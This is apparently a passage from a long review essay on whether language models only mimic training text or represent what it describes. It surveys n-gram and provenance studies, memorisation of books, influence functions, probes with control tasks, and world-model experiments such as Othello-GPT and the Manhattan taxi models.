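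The second part of the claim is that the model represents nothing of what the words are about, and proofs are a poor test of this. Lean checks a proof about primes by applying rules to symbols, without representing how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. A model might write proofs similarly, but it would also need a way to tell promising steps from valid but useless ones. It could use an internal representation of the mathematical objects or a huge number of heuristics about which manipulations tend to help, and either could lead to the same proof.

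## Tracing outputs back to the training text

Researchers can get some evidence about how a model produces its output from the training text, without looking inside the network. They can check whether word counts from that text predict what the model writes, whether passages in the output also appear in the text, and which documents made an answer more probable.

### Predicting a model from word counts

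Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a common sceptical view that language models still work like n-gram models, but at an unprecedented scale. Researchers can test this version of the surface reading by counting word sequences in a model's training text and checking how often the most frequent next token is also the model's top prediction.

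In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) ran this test on transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models. Nguyen's rules are more flexible than an ordinary n-gram model because each rule can keep, drop, or allow any substitute for each of up to seven recent tokens. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase in the training text. Another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog", so "the brown dog slept" also counts. As in an n-gram model, a token's probability is the share of these matches that it followed.

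There are 378 rules of this kind. Nguyen trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and tested it on 100 stories it had not seen. For each token, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule's most probable next token matched the model's 79% of the time. For a larger model and text from Wikipedia, they matched 68% of the time.

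These figures are less impressive than they look, because Nguyen picked a new rule for every token after seeing the model's prediction. Someone with 378 weather forecasters could match a rival's forecasts quite well by hearing each one first and then choosing the forecaster who came closest. Nguyen also tried a single fixed rule, which uses the longest recent stretch of up to seven tokens that occurs in the training text. Its predictions matched the model's on 56.7% of tokens in the stories and 43.9% in Wikipedia. Nguyen calls the 378 rules a description of the model's predictions and not an explanation, since the method gives no way to predict which rule will fit. Selecting which words to use, such as ignoring "tired" here but not in another sentence, may be most of what the model does to predict a token.

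Even if a fixed rule always agreed with the model on ordinary text, that would not show that the model uses the rule. Most tokens are easy to predict, so very different methods agree on them. After "once upon a", a counting program and a network that follows the plot would both continue with "time". A transformer's ability to represent any n-gram model does not help the sceptic's case either. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers were worse than plain counting at learning n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities.

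Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed the seven-token limit on context in *Infini-gram*. Their program finds the longest stretch of text at the end of the context that also occurs in a corpus, then predicts the next token from what followed that stretch in the corpus.

The program keeps a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, instead of a table of counts. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, so the program only has to find the first and the last. This works for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

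Liu and colleagues' program used 360 billion tokens of text to predict the next token in human-written documents. It was right 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a model limited to five-token sequences. When it could match at least 15 preceding tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. Liu and colleagues had first removed documents that overlapped too much with the test documents, so the program wasn't just retrieving the test documents.

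They then took a weighted average of the program's probabilities and those of neural language models. The mixture predicted text better than the neural models alone, and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, combined with the program, did better than Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters alone. Averaging a method with itself would gain nothing, so the neural models were not just finding the longest match. The gain also shows that they lacked some information about exact wording, and it appeared even for models trained on the same corpus.

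The longest-match program generates text poorly. Liu and colleagues report that it sometimes predicts totally irrelevant tokens, which disrupts the text that follows. A program of this kind also failed almost completely on the invented languages that Zimmerman and colleagues gave to language models. Exact matching therefore can't explain what models do on unfamiliar tasks, although a network could still be using looser statistics about which words occur together.

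### Searching for the same words

The same sorted list can be used to check whether a model's answer repeats its training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all of their training data. For the largest of them, the data comes to 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool works in five steps:

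1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the least likely stretches, measured by multiplying together how common each token is. This favours long stretches with unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

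Tracing a typical answer takes about four and a half seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In another, OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition. In one line of its working, OLMo calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found the same line in the data from OLMo's later training.

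OLMo may have copied this step from the matching line, but the calculation is standard, and two people could easily write it the same way. Even if OLMo did copy it, it still had to identify this number as the one the problem required. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the answer.

The lack of a match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables, which doesn't change what the code does. The tool still worked on snippets of seven tokens, but in longer ones the new names broke up the matches and the true source no longer ranked first. Essays have the same problem. Lin points out that language models more often paraphrase without acknowledgment, or borrow the structure of someone's argument, than copy word for word.

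*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on OLMo's answers to moral questions and found little verbatim overlap with the training text. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it, so we would expect few of the matches to be there even if the model copied both at the same rate.

### Memorised books

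Longer matches are harder to explain as coincidence. A standard test of memorisation gives a model 50 tokens from a document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The probabilities of the individual tokens multiply, so even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would produce all 50 with a probability of only

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. It moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it. Most of the models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from a large book collection.

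But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, it reproduced almost the whole Harry Potter book. The table below shows how much of two novels each model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%, given the text just before each passage. All three models were trained on both novels.

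| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The difference between the novels probably arises because people quote and copy Harry Potter all over the web, so the same passages appear many times in a model's training text. To check that models weren't producing passages by luck, Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama on books published after its training. In one, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

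Commercial chatbots have memorised books too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots the opening of a book and asked them to continue it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Most attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The developers don't disclose their training data, so Ahmed and colleagues inferred from the length of the matches that the data included these passages.

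### How much a model can store

In passages like these, a model literally repeats its training text. Whether it could produce most of its output this way depends on how much it can store.

To measure this, researchers need text that no general rule can predict. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn from 2,048 equally likely options. Specifying one such token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string takes 704 bits. A model that has memorised part of a string gives it a higher probability, and the string can then be written in fewer bits with the model's help. The saving is

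bits memorised = 704 + log₂ p(string),

where the logarithm is negative. A model that has learned nothing gives the string a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, so the saving is zero. If the model gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it has memorised 604 bits. As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter using random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of parameters that developers add to a finished model. It reports 2 bits per parameter for one adapter, though that figure may be an underestimate.

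Llama 3.1 405B is too small to store most of its training text, even compressed. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could hold roughly 0.1 bits for each training token. The test documents in *Infini-gram* took about 2.2 bits per token to encode, even with the help of Llama 2 70B's predictions. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B could memorise less than a twentieth of its training text. This is a rough estimate, because the models Morris and colleagues measured had at most 20 million parameters.

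On real text, their models began to predict unseen documents better once the training text contained more information than they could store. One explanation is that a model that can't store each example separately has to save space by using what the examples have in common. When the training text was large enough and contained no duplicates, the models completed passages from it word for word no more often than passages they had never seen.

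A model may reproduce a passage from its training text without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training document that contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and the 31-digit answer. A model that can do the arithmetic would give the same answer whether or not it had seen the document. These results make it very unlikely that models mostly recite their training text.

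### Which documents shaped an answer

A model that can work out 2¹⁰⁰ still learned to do so from its training text, but a search for matching words may not find the documents it learned from. The direct way to test a document's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the answers. For a large model, this would mean repeating pretraining for every document tested.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the formula

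influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

θ is the model's parameters, and x is a training document. L(x, θ) is the model's loss on that document, and f(θ) can be taken as the log-probability of the answer under study. ∇ denotes a list of slopes, each giving the effect of a small change in one parameter. The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. H, the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the total training loss change as the parameters move. Its inverse converts the slopes for document x into an estimate of how far the parameters would shift if x counted for more in training. A positive influence means this shift would make the answer more probable.

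For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and training sets it to the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5, by minimising the average of ½(x − θ)². The slope of the loss for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and H is 1, so giving the 9 more weight raises θ at a rate of 4. Removing the 9 takes away a weight of one third, so the estimate is that θ will fall by 4/3, to about 3.7. Retraining on 2 and 4 would actually give 3. The estimate is off because it assumes that θ keeps changing at the same rate as the weight is removed, but the error shrinks when each example is a tiny part of the data.

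The main difficulty for language models is the size of H, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation that treats the layers as independent and leaves out some of the parameters. To check it, they took a smaller set of training data, removed the most influential documents, and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

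Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on the models' answers. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 questions that required calculation. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slopes of lines. The researchers then checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each question contained the answer.

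| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For the reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the task. Ruis and colleagues found code or formulas for calculating a slope among the top 100 documents for the slope questions in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with slope questions that used different numbers. Most of the factual questions did not show this pattern, as we would expect if each one depends on documents about that particular fact.

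The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models might have retrieved their reasoning from documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues reply that the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents with those answers did not rank among the most influential. This is a good reply for simple arithmetic like 7 − 4, which must be common on the web, but a weaker one for slopes and equations, where they found answers to only three steps.

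If the result holds up, it suggests a better definition of "close" for the reach reading. The models drew on documents that used the same procedure with other numbers, and didn't need to have seen the answer. A critic could therefore claim that models succeed only where the training text demonstrates the procedure. To test this, researchers could remove every demonstration of a procedure from the training text, train a model on the rest, and see whether it can do the task.

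The result is less informative about the surface reading. From a document that shows how to calculate a slope, a model might learn to subtract and divide, or it might learn the usual layout of a worked answer and produce the numbers with separate heuristics. Ruis and colleagues found that some of the similarity between questions seemed to come from the format of the working, though they attribute most of it to the procedure.

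*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) changed the training data instead of estimating its influence. Models trained first on abstract data that follows step-by-step rules and has no real subject matter, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The first stage improved the later training. Models can therefore carry something useful from one kind of material to another that shares very few of its words, which is hard to explain if they learn only which words go together. But this result doesn't show that models with ordinary training learn to reason this way.

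Most of these methods need the training data, which the developers of leading models usually keep private. Models solved open problems in 2026, for example, but outsiders can't search those models' training text for the ideas in the proofs. The developers could run a word search, but ranking all the training text by its influence would be much harder. According to Ruis and colleagues, scoring all of a model's pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model.

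## Probes and interventions that look for internal models of a situation

The training text shows what a model could have learned from. To find out what the model represents as it processes a new story, researchers have to look at its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output.

Take a story in which Anna gives Ben a key and Ben later hands it back. On the surface reading, nothing in the network represents who has the key at any point. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small separate model trained on the language model's activations. They run the language model on thousands of such stories, record the activations at the last word of each, and label them with the person who holds the key. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the language model's parameters unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a single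 logistic unit that outputs the probability that Anna has the key. If the probe is right about stories it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about who has the key.

That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the probe itself may be computing who has the key. The activations also carry information about the words of the story, so a powerful probe could learn to track the key from those words even if the network represented nothing else. And even if the network does represent who has the key, it may not use that information, just as a camera records shadows that indicate the time of day but doesn't use them.

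### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from what the network represents. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of these labels to each word in the vocabulary, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't represent these random assignments, because Hewitt and Liang made them up. A probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

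A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table compares a linear probe with two that have a hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output).

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

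The three probes score about the same on the real task. Only the control shows that the largest one can memorise almost anything, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On another task, which involved grammatical links between words, a large probe learned the random rule slightly better than the real grammar.

The control also changed a comparison between two layers of ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

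*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probing. But even a highly selective probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers need to intervene. In the example of the key, they would stop the network partway through a run, change its activations until the probe's answer switched from Anna to Ben, and let the run continue with the text unchanged. If the model then wrote that Ben unlocked the door, the changed activations must have affected what it wrote.

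### A board the network never saw

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C4", and the network had to predict the next one. The data included no description of the board, of which squares are adjacent or of the discs' colours. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't simply memorised games, because a version trained without the quarter of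 possible games that begin on C5 had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% when the same kind of probe was trained on a network with random parameters. So the probe wasn't computing the board from the moves by itself.

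For the intervention, the researchers took 1,000 partly played games and picked one square in each. They adjusted the network's activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to the other colour, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's top predictions, and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network's predictions on the same altered boards.

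They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the average was 0.06 errors. Othello-GPT can't have learned which moves follow such boards from examples, because there are none. The probe can't have supplied the right moves either, because its training labels covered only what was on each square. The edits changed the network's internal representation of the board, and the rest of the network computed moves that fitted the changed board.

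The linear probes failed because of a mistake in the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, compared with 75% with the black and white labels.

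Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, so it can use one rule for legal moves if it stores the board from the point of view of the player about to move. A disc is then black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. No single logistic unit can detect this pattern, just as none can separate "bad" and "not good" from "good" and "not bad". A linear probe for black discs was therefore bound to fail, however well the network tracked the board. So a probe's failure can also mislead, because it may only show that the researchers looked for the wrong thing.

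The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one fixed vector to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per board, about as few as the more elaborate method did. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors per board.

### A board made of heuristics

These results don't show how the network works out the board. Othello-GPT can't update it move by move, as a person would, because it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. Researchers who examined individual units found that it seems to use a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes one. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a certain unit pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

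This rule is only roughly right. A4 traps the discs on B4 and C4 only if they belong to the opponent and D4 doesn't, but the unit responds regardless of who owns them. When the rule is wrong, later layers usually correct the mistake. The rule also applies only to these squares, so the same situation one row down needs another rule, whereas a programmer would write one rule for the whole board. Other units, in later layers, respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the whole method is a bag of heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that the network also contains a more concise algorithm.

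The network doesn't always use its internal board to predict legal moves, either. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut that doesn't need the complete board may be enough. But editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with about 0.11 errors per board, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

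The heuristics are about discs and squares, and together they maintain a board that affects Othello-GPT's moves. They therefore don't support the claim, which people sometimes make, that the network has no model of the game. The surface reading is false of Othello-GPT because its activations track the situation, and changing them changes the output to match. The heuristics are more relevant to the reach reading, since a set of rules that are each only usually right can break down in positions where several fail at once.

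### Programs with new meanings

Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn what computer code means from text that pairs programs with their results, but only if its developers had equipped it to interpret such pairs. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether training on prediction alone would be enough. Their programs steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles, using five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training example showed five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and then the program, but never where the robot was partway through.

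A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict this text. Given new pairs of grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. As the model wrote, Jin and Rinard probed it for the robot's state after each command, meaning its position relative to the start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Average accuracy over the three was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a probe with two hidden layers.

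The activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to run the program itself. Random labels can't test for this, because no probe could predict them by running the program. Jin and Rinard instead gave the commands new meanings. In the "flip" version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, every command changes meaning. For example, "turn right" means move forward. They took the programs the model had written, worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict this from the original activations. If the activations were only a list of commands, the new meanings should be about as easy for a probe to learn as the old ones.

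| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the original meanings. The evidence is the gaps between those results and the results for meanings the model had never encountered, not the 82.3% itself, because a probe could reach most of that figure with the unfamiliar meanings too.

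The adversarial gaps are larger but hard to interpret. Under the original meanings only two of the five commands turn the robot, while under the adversarial ones four do, so the robot's direction may be harder to predict. The flip version is a fairer comparison because it is a mirror image of the original. Its gap is 5.9 points for the linear probe but only 1.7 for the largest probe. These gaps may understate the effect, since a probe could start from the robot's real state and reflect it. The linear probe's gap also grew during training as the model got better at writing programs, which a fixed difference in difficulty wouldn't explain.

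Jin and Rinard also report signs that the model represents states it has yet to reach. Their largest probe predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, slightly above the 75.6% achievable by knowing the current state and assuming it wouldn't change. But one command ahead, the probe did worse than this baseline, at 79.2% against 83.9%, so the evidence for planning is weak. They changed only the probe's task, never the model's activations. The experiment therefore suggests that the model represents what the commands do, but doesn't show that it uses this representation to write programs, whereas editing the Othello model's internal board did show that the model used it to choose moves.

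### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Researchers have to decide what to look for before they train a probe, and the trouble with black and white discs shows how easily they can choose badly. In a model trained on the whole web, they could hardly list the candidates. A sparse autoencoder searches without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations h as a sum,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

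where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f says how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both errors in the sum and large totals of the f's, so the autoencoder learns to describe each list with only a few of its features. Researchers then read the passages on which a feature is most active and try to work out what they have in common.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. One of these features was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

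To call this a feature for the bridge, the researchers needed it to be specific (active only when the bridge was relevant) and sensitive (active whenever the bridge came up). They tested specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well passages matched the description. Passages that activated the feature strongly were almost always about the bridge, but those that activated it weakly were less reliably so. The evidence for sensitivity was mostly examples rather than measurements. The feature responded to the bridge's name in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text.

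They then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually says it is an AI and has no body. With the feature amplified, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, which mentioned the bridge in almost every response. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

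The experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes. It is much weaker evidence that the model represents the bridge as a thing in the world, with a location and two ends. A feature that merely made words associated with the bridge more likely could also have made every answer drift towards it. The feature also responds to photographs and other languages, so it doesn't depend on particular words, but it could still just mark a topic. Setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum also puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

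The Othello edits were more informative because the rules determine exactly how the legal moves should change when a disc does. An equivalent test might replace the feature with one for London's Tower Bridge partway through a question about a boat passing under the bridge. If the model then named the Thames and gave the boat a different route to the sea, the feature would be affecting more than the topic of the answer.

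### Taxis and planets

Other researchers have found models that predict very well but seem to represent the situation incorrectly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) begin by warning that a program can make mostly legal moves in a game without tracking the state of the game. In their example, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, and keeps no record of the discs, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

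They proposed a stricter test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, any continuation possible after one must be possible after the other. They applied this test to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan's network of 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" and "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, and another from routes that wandered at random.

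Almost every turn the models predicted was legal, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. But on the new test, where a perfect model scores 1, it scored 0.10 and the model trained on random routes scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. The maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes with the same number of random errors added looked much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone didn't explain the result.

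They also forced the models off their chosen routes. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with another legal one, the model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions on only 69% of trips, down from 99%. At 10%, this fell to 8%. The accuracy of the model trained on random routes hardly fell until detours affected most turns. Likewise in Othello, a model trained on random games handled forced moves well, but one trained on championship games did not. The reason may be that sensible play reaches only a small share of the possible positions, where rules of thumb are good enough.

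Larger models had trouble too. GPT-4 always solved three-person seating puzzles when the clues determined who sat where. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it allowed the same further statements after different sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible.

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), is about planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

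F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and tides, about which Kepler's ellipses say nothing. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. For one set of solar systems, the result was that the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which makes no physical sense and doesn't even mention the distance. Other sets gave different formulas. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

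The researchers concluded that the transformer had learned separate heuristics instead of a single law. They also found that Othello models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced had the same legal moves as the real one.

### How a good map can produce bad directions

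These results seem to contradict the findings from editing Othello-GPT's internal boards. The conflict is largest for the taxi model trained on random routes, because later researchers found an accurate map inside it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a direction in the model's activations for each intersection and used these directions to identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

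They also edited the model's activations to change where it represented the taxi as being. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. While the taxi was at one of them, they subtracted the activation direction for that intersection and added the direction for the other. The model then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections and 0% without an edit. They also found a "compass", a set of activations that tracks which way the destination lies. The taxi went north when they fixed the compass to north, and when they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

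The model went wrong because it lost track of where the taxi was. It has only 1,600 numbers at each step with which to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so the directions that represent them overlap, and a strong signal for one intersection also partly activates others. Trips usually started about nine moves from their destination during training, but the typical distance was 32 in the tests that produced the strange map. Late in such a trip, the signal for the taxi's position gets weaker, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger than it. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at a different intersection.

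To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the stricter test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The impossible streets therefore came at least partly from the model losing track of its position on an accurate map. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions, so when the overlap led the model to mistake one for another, it often did no harm. Vafa and colleagues had treated this sort of grouping as a sign that a model lacks an accurate map, but here the model has one, and the grouping prevents some errors.

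This doesn't apply to every taxi model. In the one trained on shortest routes, only 12.7% of intersections passed the 90% test, and when Beckmann and colleagues forced it to take detours, it never reached its destination. A probe in the 2024 study had found the taxi's position 91% of the time in that model, but it counted steps along routes instead of intersections, which is another reason not to rely on a single probing score. The map doesn't make the better model reliable either. That model is close to a real case of a network that tracks its situation accurately only when the situation resembles its training data. The surface reading is false of it, but a version of the reach reading is true. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) kept its test trips within the range of the training data so that failures to plan a long trip wouldn't look like errors in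 the map.

The planets need a different explanation, because in that case the network seems to have lacked the relevant representation. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the 2025 study turned positions into tokens. The study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and each bin began training with its own random list of numbers. Neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the network never fully learned how they were arranged. This made it hard for the network to work out distances accurately, and so to find a law that depends on them.

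Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the transformers could use. The table shows how well linear probes could recover quantities describing the force and the shape of the ellipse, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
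|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With only two, it has too little of the orbit to do this, and the probe finds something very close to Newton's force. These results come from probes alone, without any edits, so they don't prove that either network uses what the probe found. But they suggest why a network can make excellent predictions and still yield a nonsensical force law. The ellipse was enough for the task, and over long stretches it even predicted better than the force did.

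A phrase like "has a world model" hides these differences. Othello-GPT represents the discs because it can't predict legal moves well without them, whereas a network can predict orbits without representing forces. A network may also represent what matters but fail to use it when an input is unusual, as the taxi model did on long trips. A probe or an edit can therefore succeed on a model that fails a behavioural test, and both results can be correct.

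### Larger models

Most of these experiments used small networks in worlds with simple rules, because researchers need to know the true state of the board or the taxi to check their results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board. This suggests the original finding wasn't a quirk of one small network. But these models had trained on Othello games, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text tracks the situations that text describes.

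Recent work on language models often studies their own reasoning rather than their internal models of a situation. Researchers can copy activations from a run in which a model writes out its working into a run in which it has to answer at once. Sometimes this is enough for the model to recover the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether the transfer would work.

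Activations from early in the working are more likely to help than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the model was. To rule this out, the researchers adapted Hewitt and Liang's control by shuffling the labels among activations from the same point in the working. This kept the success rate at each point but broke any link between the labels and particular activations. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. All 50 probes in their main results beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

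So the helpful activations differ from the others in something besides their position in the working. That something could be a partial result, such as a number carried over from an earlier step, or only a sign that the model has settled on the right kind of method. To find out which, researchers would have to trace what the later layers do with it.

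## Computations that have been reverse-engineered

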